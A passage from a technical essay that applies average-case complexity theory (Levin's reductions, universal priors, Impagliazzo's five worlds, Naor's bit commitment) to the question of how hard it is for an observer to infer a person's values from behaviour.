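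That makes sense for many purposes, but the difference matters when the task is to infer someone's values. If the method returns no answer, the assistant can ask Ana where she wants to go. If it returns the wrong answer, that she loves the café, the assistant will drive her there without asking. Checking the answer against the record sometimes helps. But when Beth walks away from the coffee machine, the observer may conclude that no setting of the switches works. There is probably no quick way to check that conclusion.

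### Which distributions to allow

If the theory allowed every distribution, average-case hardness would be the same as worst-case hardness, because one could put all the probability on the hardest instances. Levin therefore considered only computable distributions. A distribution is computable in this sense if a polynomial-time algorithm can calculate the total probability of all instances up to and including any given one in dictionary order. The uniform distribution and many others qualify.

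Shai Ben-David and colleagues later proposed the class of samplable distributions, from which a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can draw instances. Every computable distribution is samplable, but the reverse is probably false, as preference inference illustrates. If the planner is fast, it is easy to generate a record of behaviour by picking a person's values at random, running the planner and writing down what she does. But computing the probability of a given record may require adding up the probabilities of all the values that could have led to it, and there may be exponentially many.

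Goldreich argues that samplable distributions cover everything that can occur in practice, because we should model the world as a feasible random process. This assumption is plausible, but a process counts as feasible only if it runs in time polynomial in the size of the instance it produces. People and their surroundings have very long histories, so the process that produced them may not meet this condition.

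### The hardest distributional problem

Nobody has proved that any NP problem is hard on average under a samplable distribution, and such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Levin instead found a distributional problem that is hard on average if any problem in a large class is. This class, often called distributional NP, consists of all NP problems paired with computable distributions.

As in the worst-case theory, the tool for comparing two problems is a reduction, a fast translation $f$ that turns instances of one problem into instances of the other with the same answer. But the translation must also respect the distributions. If $D$ is the distribution of the original problem and $D'$ that of the target problem, then for every target instance $y$,

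$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[f(x)=y]\;\le\; p(n)\cdot D'(y)$$

for some polynomial $p$. In other words, the translation may not produce any instance much more often than the target distribution does. Suppose a method for the target problem fails on one instance in a billion, and $p(n)$ is 1,000. Then it fails on at most one in a million of the translated instances. Without this condition, the translation could send every likely instance into the one-in-a-billion set where the method fails.

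The coffee machine from the worst-case argument breaks this rule if the goal is to infer preferences in real homes, because such a machine would almost never be found in a real kitchen. A method could fail on all these machines and still succeed in every real home. Most standard NP-completeness proofs have the same limitation, because they turn ordinary instances of one problem into bizarre instances of another.

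Levin's original complete problem was about tiling, but surveys now usually present bounded halting instead. An instance consists of a program $M$, an input $x$ and a time limit $t$, and the question is whether some string $y$ makes $M$ accept the pair $(x,y)$ within $t$ steps. Coin tosses determine $M$ and $x$, so for a given total length, an instance has probability proportional to $2^{-(|M|+|x|)}$, where the bars denote length in bits.

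Every NP problem is a special case of bounded halting, with $M$ as the program that checks proposed solutions. But using $M$ and $x$ directly as the input can violate the condition on distributions. For example, if a 100-bit instance $x$ has probability 1/8 in the original problem, coin tosses will still produce it with probability only $2^{-100}$.

The remedy is to compress the instance first:

1. Line up all instances of a given length in dictionary order, and assign each one a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 that is as long as its probability.
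2. Replace each likely instance with a short binary number that lies in its stretch. A stretch of length 1/8 always contains a number with at most four binary digits, and since stretches don't overlap, the number identifies the instance. Unlikely instances can stay as they are.
3. Replace $M$ with a program that accepts a proposed solution only if it includes the original instance, the code matches that instance, and the solution is correct.

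An instance of probability $q$ gets a code of about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which coin tosses produce with probability about $q$, so the condition holds. Finding the ends of a stretch requires the total probability of everything before it, which a computable distribution makes available. So if some method solves bounded halting in polynomial time on average, every problem in distributional NP has such a method too. Ben-David and colleagues showed that the same is true for finding solutions, not just for deciding whether they exist.

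In 1990 Impagliazzo and Levin extended the result to samplable distributions in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances than Picking Uniformly at Random*. They proved that if any NP problem is hard on average under some samplable distribution, then some NP problem is hard on average under the uniform distribution.

For a samplable distribution, we may be unable to compute where an instance's stretch begins, so the compression above doesn't work. Goldreich's account of the proof instead uses random hash functions, which scatter long strings over a set of short labels. Suppose a sampler picks uniformly from $2^{20}$ (about a million) of the possible 100-bit strings. The reduction chooses a random hash function with 20-bit labels and replaces the instance $x$ with the hash function and $x$'s label. The new problem is to find coin tosses that make the sampler output a string with that label,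 together with a solution for that string. Anyone can check such an answer by rerunning the sampler.

If the hash function scatters strings perfectly, there is about a 37% chance that no other string in the set has the same label as $x$. In that case, any answer to the new problem contains a solution for $x$. If the answer concerns another string, one can try again with a new hash function. The label has to be about the right length. With 10-bit labels, about a thousand strings would share each label. With 30-bit labels, the strings would occupy only about one label in a thousand, so the translated instances would be far from uniform. When the right length is unknown, a guess works often enough.

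The theorem implies that if bounded halting is easy on average, then so is every version of preference inference that lies in NP, for any population of people and environments that a feasible process can generate. It doesn't imply that preference inference is hard on average if bounded halting is.

### What a completeness proof would show

Proving that a version of preference inference is complete for distributional NP under some distribution would be a weak result, because almost every NP-complete problem seems to have such a distribution.

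One can easily construct a hard samplable distribution for an NP-complete problem by drawing random instances of a problem that is hard on average and putting them through an ordinary NP-completeness reduction, though Bogdanov and Trevisan call the result very unnatural. Livne (2006) showed in *All Natural NPC Problems Have Average-Case Complete Versions* that the distribution can even be computable. He checked this for all 21 problems in Richard Karp's classic paper on NP-completeness, including 3-colouring and the satisfiability of logical formulas.

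Livne's method for satisfiability carries over to the coffee machine. He starts with an instance $w$ of a problem already known to be complete, such as bounded halting, and translates it into a formula in the usual way. The translation may scramble the dictionary order, which would make the new distribution difficult to compute. So he also writes $w$ at the front of the formula, in brackets that are always true. On the coffee machine, (1 on or 1 off) could stand for the digit 0 and (2 on or 2 off) for the digit 1. These brackets don't affect whether the machine can make coffee. Anyone can read $w$ off the front, and the machines come in the same dictionary order as the original instances. Each machine can therefore have the same probability as its $w$, and the resulting distribution is computable.

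Suppose Beth walks away from a machine drawn from this distribution. An observer who could quickly estimate her wishes well on nearly all such machines could also quickly solve nearly all instances of any problem in distributional NP. So this form of preference inference is hard on average if any problem in that class is. But the result relies on machines that have a computer program encoded on the front in redundant brackets.

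Livne defends his distributions as fairly simple. When the original problem has uniformly random instances, the prefix is uniformly random too, and the rest of the formula can be computed quickly from it. Goldreich takes the result as a reason to doubt that computable distributions are a good model of natural ones. His open problems include finding a complete problem in which both the question and the distribution are natural. Goldreich's reading seems better suited to the question of whether real people's values are hard to infer.

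A completeness proof would still show that no single method can infer preferences quickly on average for every computable distribution of people and environments, unless all of distributional NP is easy on average. A fast method would then have to rely on specific facts about the distribution that people actually come from.

### The simplicity prior

If we don't know the real distribution, we might look for one that is suitable for a state of ignorance. Work in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners, often uses the universal distribution, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964. It assigns each string $x$ the probability

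$$m(x)=2^{-K(x)},$$

where $K(x)$ is again Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. (The programs must be in a format in which no program is the beginning of another, so that the probabilities add up to at most 1.) A string of a million zeros has a short program and so a fairly high probability. For a typical random string of the same length, the probability is around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

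Li and Vitanyi (1992) proved in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* that, under the universal distribution, the expected running time of any method that always halts is within a constant factor of its worst-case running time.

For the proof, let $x_n$ be the input of length $n$ on which the method is slowest, or the first such input if there is a tie. A short program can find $x_n$, however complicated it looks, by running the method on every input of length $n$ and printing the slowest. Apart from the number $n$, the program is the same for all lengths.

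To turn this into a bound, Li and Vitanyi use the fact that $m$ dominates every distribution $P$ that a computer can approximate from below. This means that there is a constant $c_P$ with $m(x)\ge P(x)/c_P$ for every $x$. They choose the $P$ that moves all the probability $m$ assigns to inputs of length $n$ onto the single input $x_n$. It follows that, among inputs of length $n$, the slowest has at least a share $1/c_P$ of the probability under $m$. If $T(n)$ is the worst-case time, then

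$$\frac{T(n)}{c_P}\;\le\;\text{average time under } m\;\le\; T(n).$$

Their example is Quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists. On a million items in random order it takes about 20 million steps, but simple versions take around $10^{12}$ if the list is already sorted. Sorted lists have short descriptions, so $m$ gives them high probability, and Quicksort's average time under $m$ is of the same order as its worst. Programmers guard against this because the lists they meet are often sorted or nearly so. Real inputs tend to have structure, which in this case slows the method down.

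The theorem also implies that if P ≠ NP, every method for an NP-complete problem takes more than polynomial time on average under $m$. Letting the method make mistakes hardly helps. Bogdanov and Trevisan prove that if a polynomial-time method errs on at most a $1/n^3$ share of the probability at each length, under a closely related distribution, then it errs on only finitely many inputs. The argument is similar. "The first input of length $n$ that this method gets wrong" is a short description, so for large $n$ that input's probability exceeds the permitted share.

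For an observer who starts from the universal distribution, adversarial cases of preference inference are therefore likely enough to dominate the average, even if nobody designed them. This distribution favors things that are easy to describe, and the coffee machine that best defeats the observer's method is easy to describe once the method has been described. This bears on the LessWrong objection that nobody chose human values adversarially, because hard cases can dominate the average without anyone choosing them.

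One good reason not to apply this conclusion to real people is the size of the constant. It grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes $P$, and that program has to contain the observer's method. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the theorem guarantees only that the slowest input has a probability of at least about $10^{-301}$, so a worst case of $10^{30}$ steps could add almost nothing to the average. The theorem describes how running times grow, and at any realistic size the average could be far below the worst case.

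It is also doubtful that real instances follow the universal distribution, $m$. Li and Vitanyi argue that it is a better guide to practice than the uniform distribution. If some algorithmic process generates the instances, then $m(x)$ is very likely to be within a constant factor of the true probability of whatever instance comes up. But $m$ is in effect a mixture of all such processes, including one that searches for the slowest input, and that process alone may account for the hardness. A method that is fast on average under $m$ is fast on average under every process in the mixture, but the converse fails. Quicksort is slow under $m$ but fast under the uniform distribution, which is also in the mixture. The process that searches for the slowest input has to run the method $2^n$ times for inputs of $n$ bits, or about $10^{30}$ times when $n$ is 100, and nothing in the history of an ordinary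 kitchen resembles such a search.

### Simplicity with a time limit

One amendment is to count only programs that finish quickly. Let $K^t(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t(n)$ steps, where $t$ is a polynomial and $n$ is the length of $x$. The time-limited prior then assigns $x$ a weight of $2^{-K^t(x)}$. The program that searches for the slowest input takes exponential time, so it is excluded, and Li and Vitanyi's proof no longer works.

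Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, showed that this prior is closely tied to the samplable distributions. For every polynomial $t$, some samplable distribution dominates the prior, up to a polynomial factor. One can sample from that distribution by picking a length at random, tossing coins to write a program of that length, running the program for the permitted time and keeping the output. Conversely, for every samplable distribution there is a polynomial $t$ for which the prior dominates it, again up to a polynomial factor. This direction depends on the unproven but plausible assumption that some problems solvable in exponential time have no small circuits, even if the circuits can include certain powerful extra components. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, survey later work that gets similar results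 without such an assumption by measuring complexity with programs that may toss coins.

Preference inference is therefore hard on average under some time-limited prior exactly when it is hard on average under some samplable distribution, which could be as contrived as Livne's. Under the unlimited prior, P ≠ NP was enough to make an NP-complete version hard on average. Showing average-case hardness with a time limit requires the stronger assumption that NP contains problems that are hard on average under samplable distributions, which nobody has derived from P ≠ NP.

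Antunes and Fortnow also identified, under their assumption, which inputs can still be slow. A method runs in polynomial time on average under every samplable distribution if and only if, for every polynomial $p$, its running time on every input $x$ of length $n$ is at most

$$2^{\,O(K^{p}(x)-K(x)+\log n)} .$$

The time bound depends mainly on $K^p(x)-K(x)$, which is how much longer the shortest fast program for $x$ is than the shortest program of any speed. Both programs are short for a string of zeros and about as long as the string itself for a random string, so the difference is small and the method has to be fast on these inputs. It may be slow only on inputs that have a short program but no fast program of similar length. If the shortest program for a 100-bit input has 30 bits and the shortest fast one has 90, the method may take $2^{60}$ steps, or some fixed power of that. The slowest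 input in Li and Vitanyi's proof can be of this kind, because its short program involves an exponential search.

Evolution and culture took a long time to shape human values, too. It is an empirical question about people whether that process left structure that only a long computation can unpack.

Whether a problem is hard on average depends on the distribution of its instances. JoshuaZ claimed on LessWrong that the average instance of many problems is almost as hard as the hardest, and a version of this claim can be proved under the universal distribution. His opponent, who expected real problems to have helpful structure, had a different distribution in mind, and none of these theorems shows that he was wrong about that distribution. To settle their disagreement, someone would have to describe the process that produces real people and their surroundings, at least well enough to tell which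 instances are likely.

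## What each of Impagliazzo's five worlds implies for inferring values

Nobody can fully describe the process that produces people and their surroundings, but we know that values come first and behaviour follows from them. Preference inference therefore deals with planted instances, which are generated together with their answers. A sudoku is usually planted too, because the setter fills in the whole grid before erasing most of it.

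Whether planted instances are hard on average depends on a different conjecture from the one for NP problems in general. Impagliazzo described the possibilities as five worlds in 1995, and theorists still don't know which one we live in.

| World | NP in the worst case | NP on average | One-way functions | Public-key cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | easy | easy | no | no |
| Heuristica | hard | easy | no | no |
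| Pessiland | hard | hard | no | no |
| Minicrypt | hard | hard | yes | no |
| Cryptomania | hard | hard | yes | yes |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes seems to be an example, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Public-key cryptography lets two strangers agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap.

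Impagliazzo illustrates the worlds with a story about the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, who embarrassed his teacher by adding the numbers from 1 to 100 almost instantly. To get revenge, the teacher, whom Impagliazzo calls Professor Grouse, has to set a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer he can show the class afterwards. Someone who wants to hide their values from an observer is in a similar position to Grouse, because they know their values and don't want the observer to find them.

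### Algorithmica

In Algorithmica, either P = NP or something close to it is true, such as every NP problem having a fast randomized algorithm. Grouse, the teacher, cannot set a problem that stumps his student Gauss, because Gauss can turn any quick way of checking an answer into a quick way of finding one.

An observer inferring preferences can likewise quickly find a reward function that fits the record, if the planner is fast. The suitcase and coffee machine questions become easy too, since a fast method for NP also settles the questions in coNP. Impagliazzo adds that people in Algorithmica could estimate the probability of an event given the observed facts, even when exponentially many histories might have led to it. An observer could therefore estimate how likely each possible set of values is, given the behaviour.

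He also expects machine learning to become trivial. From enough examples of an expert's work, a computer could find the simplest program that gives the same results. An observer could find such a program for Ana, and it would imitate her very well. But it wouldn't reveal what she wants, because Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations fit the imitation as well as they fit Ana.

### Heuristica

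In Heuristica, NP problems have hard instances, but these are hard to find because every NP problem is easy on average under every samplable distribution. Grouse might need a week to come up with a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day, and a year for one that Gauss can't solve in a month.

This follows from Levin's definition of "easy on average", which requires slower instances to be correspondingly rarer. Suppose one instance in $\sqrt{T}$ takes the observer more than $T$ steps. Someone who picks instances at random must then try about 1,000 to find one that takes more than a million steps, and still has to recognise it. A cleverer search doesn't help much, because the search itself generates instances, and the observer's average running time is polynomial in the time the search takes.

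Hiding one's values takes a lot of effort in Heuristica. Suppose Ana spends an hour each morning planning a misleading route so that an observer won't learn she loves the park. On average, this delays the observer by at most a fixed power of the time she spent planning, and a faster computer may cancel the delay. Impagliazzo advises assuming that people who want to break a system will devote far more resources to it than its users routinely do.

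Most people aren't trying to make their values hard to compute, and Impagliazzo presumes that people in real life don't search for hard instances just to cause trouble.

### Pessiland and planted instances

In Pessiland, some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist. Impagliazzo considers it the worst of the five worlds. The theorist Eric Allender agrees in Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?*, because it has the drawbacks of hard problems without the benefit of cryptography. But Pessiland is much better for inferring preferences than this reputation suggests.

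In Pessiland, Grouse can set problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. To see why he can't, suppose he had a fast procedure that tossed coins and produced hard problems along with their solutions. The function that takes the coin tosses and returns only the problem would be easy to compute, and since Pessiland has no one-way functions, it would also be easy to invert. Gauss could then find tosses that lead to the problem, run Grouse's procedure on them and read off a solution.

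The same argument applies to a procedure that produces people. Suppose it tosses coins to choose an environment and a person's values, then runs her planner and records what she does. The observer sees the environment and the record, and finds coin tosses that would have produced both, including tosses that determine a set of values.

If people are the output of a fast process, whether preference inference can be hard on average therefore depends on whether one-way functions exist. It isn't enough for NP to be hard on average, because in Pessiland hard instances are common but no fast process can generate them together with their answers. A person who acts on her values is a fast process that generates instances together with their answers.

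### Running a person backwards

Finding one set of values that fits isn't enough, because many sets may fit and some are more likely than others. Let $r$ be the coin tosses, $v(r)$ the values they lead to, and $f(r)=(E,b)$ the environment and behaviour that the observer sees. The correct probability of a set of values $v$, given what the observer has seen, is

$$\Pr[v\mid E,b]=\frac{\#\{r : f(r)=(E,b)\text{ and } v(r)=v\}}{\#\{r : f(r)=(E,b)\}} .$$

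This is the posterior probability from Bayes' rule. An observer that could pick uniformly among all the coin tosses that fit would pick each set of values with exactly this probability.

For example, suppose three coin tosses determine Ana's preferences and weaknesses. The first decides whether she prefers the park or the café. If the other two both come up heads, she has a weakness for pastry, which takes her to the café even if she prefers the park. Of the eight possible sequences, five make her turn right: the four in which she prefers the café, and the one in which she prefers the park but has the weakness for pastry. A uniform choice among these five gives "café" with probability 4/5. An ordinary inverter, however, only has to find some sequence that fits. It might return the one in which she prefers the park every time, and the observer would conclude that everyone who turns right prefers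 the park.

Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 how to avoid this. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm can take a typical output of any easily computed function and pick almost uniformly among the inputs that produce it. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues, 2026) notes that one can "reverse sample" the randomness behind an output in this way if and only if one-way functions don't exist. It also cites a related result by Impagliazzo that, under the same condition, one can approximate the probability that a given random process produces a given output. An observer could use this to compare two theories of Ana's planner by how likely each makes her behaviour.

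The proof uses random hash functions, as Impagliazzo and Levin's proof about samplable distributions does. Suppose 1,000 series of coin tosses fit the record of what Ana did. The observer chooses a random hash function that gives each series one of the 16,384 possible 14-bit labels, then picks a label at random. It uses the inverter to look for a series that has that label and fits the record. About one label in 17 belongs to such a series, so the observer needs about 17 tries on average. Few of the 1,000 series share a label with another, so each has nearly the same chance of being found. Longer labels make the choice more even but require more tries. An observer that doesn't know how many series fit can start with very long labels and shorten them until the inverter finds a series.

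The inverter has to be very reliable for this to work. *Statistical Zero Knowledge and quantum one-way functions* restates the result that an inverter with success probability $1-\delta^2/n$ gives a sampler whose error is at most proportional to $\delta$. For $n=100$ and $\delta=0.01$, the inverter can fail only once in a million attempts. The paper also proves a quantum version of the theorem.

An assistant that draws 10,000 such samples can estimate how likely Ana is to prefer the café. The estimate will be accurate to within about one percentage point, apart from the sampler's own error, so the assistant can choose almost as well as an observer with unlimited computing power. Both will sometimes be wrong about her, because people who turn right don't all want the same thing.

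### What the theorem doesn't guarantee

*Coin Flipping of Any Constant Bias Implies One-Way Functions* (2021) states the theorem exactly. The observer can choose any error $\xi = 1/p(n)$, where $p$ is a polynomial and $n$ is the number of coin tosses. The sampler's probabilities are then all within $\xi$ of the correct ones, except in a share $\xi$ of cases. With $\xi=0.01$, the observer's probabilities are within one percentage point of the correct ones for at least 99% of people. A smaller error takes more time, and the theorem does not cover an error that shrinks faster than every $1/p(n)$.

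The guarantee holds for infinitely many values of $n$, but not necessarily all of them, because a function fails to be one-way if somebody can invert it at infinitely many sizes. In principle, the guarantee could fail at all the sizes that matter to us. Impagliazzo set this possibility aside, noting that it would move us between worlds as technology advanced.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the people that the assumed generator produces. If the real population differs, the observer may still succeed as long as no record appears much more often than the generator predicts (the same condition that average-case reductions have to meet), but the theorem guarantees nothing if some record does.

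Even a perfect sampler returns the posterior for the generator that the observer assumed. It can't detect Armstrong and Mindermann's sign flip, for example, so the observer still has to supply assumptions about how people reason.

The theorem also requires the generator to run in polynomial time, so it doesn't cover a perfectly rational Beth unless P = NP. In Pessiland, there could be a distribution of coffee machines on which her wishes are hard to infer on average. The theorem does apply to a Beth who only spends five minutes trying the switches.

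Finally, a polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use. A generator that simulated a person's life in any detail would use an enormous number of coin tosses, and even an algorithm that took the square of that number of steps could be impractical. People would also have to find the algorithm, though they wouldn't need a new one for every generator, because Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any function is. A method for inverting it would lead to methods for inverting all the others.

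The theorem averages over environments as well as people, so in Pessiland an observer could fail with almost everyone in some rare environments. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys results implying that this can't happen in Heuristica. If every NP problem is easy on average, then estimating the length of the shortest fast program that prints a given string is easy even in the worst case.

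A fast method for that problem rules out auxiliary-input one-way functions, which are hard to invert only for certain choices of an additional public input. Here the environment can serve as the public input. So in Heuristica, an observer in any environment, however contrived, can infer most people's values about as well as the data allow, provided the people have fast planners. In Pessiland, auxiliary-input one-way functions may exist.

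The observer doesn't need to know the generator just to predict behaviour. Impagliazzo and Levin showed that without one-way functions, one can learn to predict an unknown algorithm by watching what it does on inputs from a samplable distribution. For this reason, *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) mentions "Learnabilica" as an alternative name for Pessiland. But predicting what Ana will do next doesn't separate her values from her planner. To separate them, the observer needs a generator in which some of the coin tosses stand for values.

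### Minicrypt: a walk that hides a preference

One-way functions exist in Minicrypt, so Grouse finally wins. He picks a secret $x$, computes $y=f(x)$ with a one-way function $f$, and asks the class for any $x'$ with $f(x')=y$. He can present $x$ as a solution at the end of the lesson.

The same trick can hide a person's values, even if she does no difficult thinking. The example below applies Moni Naor's 1991 cryptographic scheme to preferences. It combines known theorems but is not a published result about preference inference.

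Naor's scheme is a bit commitment, which is like sealing a yes or a no in an envelope. The recipient can't tell what is inside, and the sender can't change it later. The scheme needs a pseudorandom generator $G$, which stretches a short random string (the seed) into a longer string that no efficient method can distinguish from coin tosses. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed how to build such a generator from any one-way function. Naor's scheme uses a $G$ that stretches an $n$-bit seed to $3n$ bits.

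Suppose Dora walks through a garden with $3n$ forks. At each fork she goes left (0) or right (1), and the two paths then rejoin. Each fork has a lamp, and a coin toss decides whether it is lit. Dora has a preferred direction at every fork and gets a reward of 1 each time she takes it. At the end of the garden, a kiosk serves tea and coffee. She gets a reward of 1 for the drink she prefers and 0 for the other.

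A random seed $s$ of $n$ bits and her taste in drinks determine all her preferences. If she prefers tea, her favourite walk is $G(s)$. If she prefers coffee, it is $G(s)$ with the direction reversed at every lit fork. The two tastes are equally common. The observer knows all of this except the seed and which drink she prefers, watches the entire walk, and has to bring her a drink before she reaches the kiosk.

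With $n=2$, there are four seeds and six forks. Take a made-up $G$, and suppose that the first three lamps are lit.

| Seed | Walk if she prefers tea | Walk if she prefers coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 010011 | 101011 |
| 01 | 110100 | 001100 |
| 10 | 001110 | 110110 |
| 11 | 101001 | 010001 |

All eight walks are different, so Dora's walk reveals which drink she wants. For instance, if she walks 110110, her seed is 10 and she wants coffee.

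The same is almost always true for larger $n$. A walk can fit both drinks only if two seeds $s$ and $s'$ give strings $G(s)$ and $G(s')$ that differ at exactly the lit forks. There are $2^{2n}$ pairs of seeds, and each pair causes trouble for only one of the $2^{3n}$ possible lamp settings. So the chance that any walk is ambiguous is at most

$$\frac{2^{2n}}{2^{3n}}=2^{-n}.$$

For $n=100$, this is less than one in $10^{30}$. Dora's preference is identifiable for all practical purposes, so an observer with unlimited computing power would bring her the right drink.

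But no efficient observer can do appreciably better than guessing. Suppose one could name the drink with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$. Then we could use it to tell whether a string $z$ of $3n$ bits came from $G$ or from coin tosses:

1. Pick a drink and a lamp setting at random.
2. If the drink is coffee, reverse $z$ at the lit forks. If it is tea, leave $z$ alone.
3. Show the observer the result and the lamps, and see whether it names the right drink.

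If $z$ came from coin tosses, reversing some of its bits gives another string of coin tosses. That string contains no information about the drink, so the observer is right exactly half the time. If $z$ came from $G$, the observer sees an ordinary walk of Dora's and is right with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$. Comparing the two success rates would distinguish $G$ from coin tosses, which is impossible by assumption. So $\varepsilon$ is eventually smaller than $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$.

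Bringing the wrong drink has a regret of 1. An efficient observer therefore has an expected regret of almost exactly 1/2, the same as if it hadn't watched her, while an unlimited observer's is practically zero. For $n=100$, the walk has 300 forks, but there are about $10^{30}$ seeds to try.

Dora can plan quickly because she computes her favourite walk from the seed and takes the better path each time, without searching. Unlike the coffee machine case, this one stays hard when the person is no better at searching than the observer, and it is hard on nearly every walk, not just a few contrived ones. Dora is also perfectly rational, and the observer knows it.

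She can make the inference easy at any time by revealing her seed $s$. The observer can then compute $G(s)$, compare it with the walk, and confirm her taste in drinks almost at once.

### Watching for longer

The example as described hides Dora's taste for only one day. If the lamps change overnight and she keeps the same seed, she reveals her taste, because a tea drinker repeats her walk exactly and a coffee drinker doesn't. She therefore needs a new seed each day. She can get one from a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and an input, such as the date, and returns values that no efficient observer without the key can tell from coin tosses. One-way functions are enough to build pseudorandom functions too. Dora's key and taste in drinks can then stay fixed, and an efficient observer who sees any polynomial number of her walks can do no better than guess which drink she prefers.

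More observation can't solve the problem in general either. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) notes that if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can learn to predict every efficiently generated sequence, even from polynomially many observations. Goldberg and colleagues' survey includes a simple proof for a related task. Suppose a person accepts or declines each offer according to a pseudorandom function with a secret key. An efficient learner that saw her responses to many random offers and then predicted her next response noticeably better than chance could distinguish the function from truly random responses, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out.

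The lamps are a convenience that ensures the walk determines the drink. They correspond to the random string that the recipient sends in Naor's original scheme so that the sender can't cheat. In *Derandomization in Cryptography*, Barak, Ong and Vadhan construct a commitment that needs no such message, under an additional assumption about pseudorandom generators.

Hirahara and Nanashima note that one-way functions are also necessary for commitments, which agrees with the result for Pessiland. If one-way functions don't exist, an observer can run Dora's walk backwards, like anyone else's. If they do exist, no efficient method can infer preferences for every population that a fast process can generate.

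The values of people in real populations might still be easy to infer. Goldberg and colleagues make a similar point about machine learning. Its success in practice doesn't contradict these results, which rule out only methods that can learn every function a reasonably small circuit can compute. Nobody has shown that the methods people use can do that, and as far as anyone knows they don't break standard cryptography.

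### Cryptomania

In Cryptomania, Grouse and his favourite student can talk openly in class and agree on a problem that both of them can solve but Gauss can't.

In Minicrypt, Dora can make her walk readable to her own assistant only if the two of them have already shared a key in private. In Cryptomania, they can agree on a key in public even if they have never met, and an observer that overhears every word still learns nothing useful about which drink she likes.

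The standard public-key methods also let a group compute a function of everyone's secret inputs without revealing the inputs. Impagliazzo's example is a secure electronic vote. A town could count the residents who want a new park without anyone learning how a particular resident feels. An AI that needed only the total could get it without inferring any individual's values, if people took part and answered honestly.

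These possibilities matter for privacy, but they hardly affect how hard it is for an outsider to infer values. Minicrypt already contains populations whose values an efficient observer can't infer better than by guessing, and Cryptomania can't make an outsider's guess at a hidden yes or no less accurate than that.

### Values that nobody has worked out yet

So far, "values" has meant whatever currently drives a person's behaviour. But some people use the word for what a person would want after long reflection, with more time and information than anyone has. Values in this sense may never have existed in anybody's head, and the process that produced the behaviour didn't produce them, so the instance may not be planted. No published theorem treats reflective values this way, so what follows is an argument from the definitions and from results about other problems.

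A long reflection isn't enough to make an instance unplanted. Suppose we can describe Ana's reflection as a polynomial-time procedure that starts from her present character. In a world without one-way functions, the observer can sample a character from the posterior and run the procedure on it. This samples her reflective values with the right probabilities, even though nobody had worked them out before.

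The method fails if the reflection takes more than polynomial time, or if we define its result by a condition rather than a procedure. For example, we might define Ana's reflective values as the simplest principle that agrees with nearly all her considered judgements about particular cases. John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgements until they fit together, is similar in spirit. Ana's judgements come from her upbringing, her friends and her moods. If no simple principle produced them, running that history backwards won't reveal the one that fits them best, so we would have to search for it.

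Hirahara and Nanashima study a general version of this search. The observer gets examples labelled yes or no and has to decide whether some fast program of length $s$ agrees with nearly all the labels, or whether every program up to $\sigma$ times as long does little better than guessing. The difficulty depends on $\sigma$ and on $\ell$, the number of bits of outside help a sampler would need to produce the examples.

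If $\sigma$ is slightly smaller than $\ell$ ($\ell^{1-o(1)}$), the problem is provably hard on average exactly when NP is. If $\sigma$ is a sufficiently large constant times $\ell$, it is provably hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist. So in Pessiland, an observer could usually tell whether a principle of 1,000 bits fits Ana's judgements or whether even principles many times longer fail. Finer distinctions could be infeasible, and a rough estimate of the length wouldn't determine what the principle recommends. But the hardness result guarantees only that some samplable distribution is hard, and Ana's judgements may not resemble it.

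Heuristica might not be safe either. Suppose we require a principle that Ana would keep after hearing any argument up to some length. Checking a principle means confirming that no such argument would make her drop it, and finding a principle that passes requires another search. Both steps are easy in Algorithmica, as long as a computer can quickly tell whether a given argument would change her mind.

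In Heuristica, the check works on most principles, but it could fail on exactly the rare ones that survive every argument, which are the only ones we care about. Impagliazzo raises the same difficulty about designing the smallest circuit for a given task. A method that can verify most circuits may fail on the minimal ones, and we have no reason to expect those to follow a convenient distribution.

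Reflection can also go wrong in Heuristica because the answer to one question tends to raise another. Impagliazzo supposes that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up. If Ana's first question takes time $T$ to think up, it takes $2T$ to answer. The next question depends on that answer, so it takes $3T$ to reach and another $6T$ to answer, for a total of $9T$. The total triples with each question, so after ten questions it is $3^{10}\,T$. If $T$ is one day, that is 59,049 days, or more than 160 years. In Algorithmica, the time needed to answer each question depends on its length, not on how long it took to think up.

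Even Algorithmica does not help with every kind of reflection. In that world P = NP, so answers that are quick to check are also quick to find. But if Ana's reflective values are whatever she would believe after $2^n$ steps of thought, there may be no way to check a proposed answer without going through all the steps.

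## What is known about which of the five worlds is ours

Nobody has ruled out any of the five worlds. If one-way functions exist, then some NP problems are hard on average, and if some NP problems are hard on average, then P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved either converse. A proof that average-case hardness implies one-way functions exist would rule out Pessiland, and a proof that P ≠ NP implies average-case hardness would rule out Heuristica.

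Some years before the results of 2026, the theorist Yuval Ishai told Quanta Magazine that most cryptographers believe we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. Ryan Williams of MIT added that the general consensus is that theorists can eventually rule out Pessiland. The evidence for these beliefs is mostly failed attempts to find fast methods for NP-complete problems, which date back to the 1970s, and to break candidate one-way functions, which go back almost as far. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the searchers were, and in 2026 AI systems turned out to be much better at searching than people.

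### The simplest account of a record

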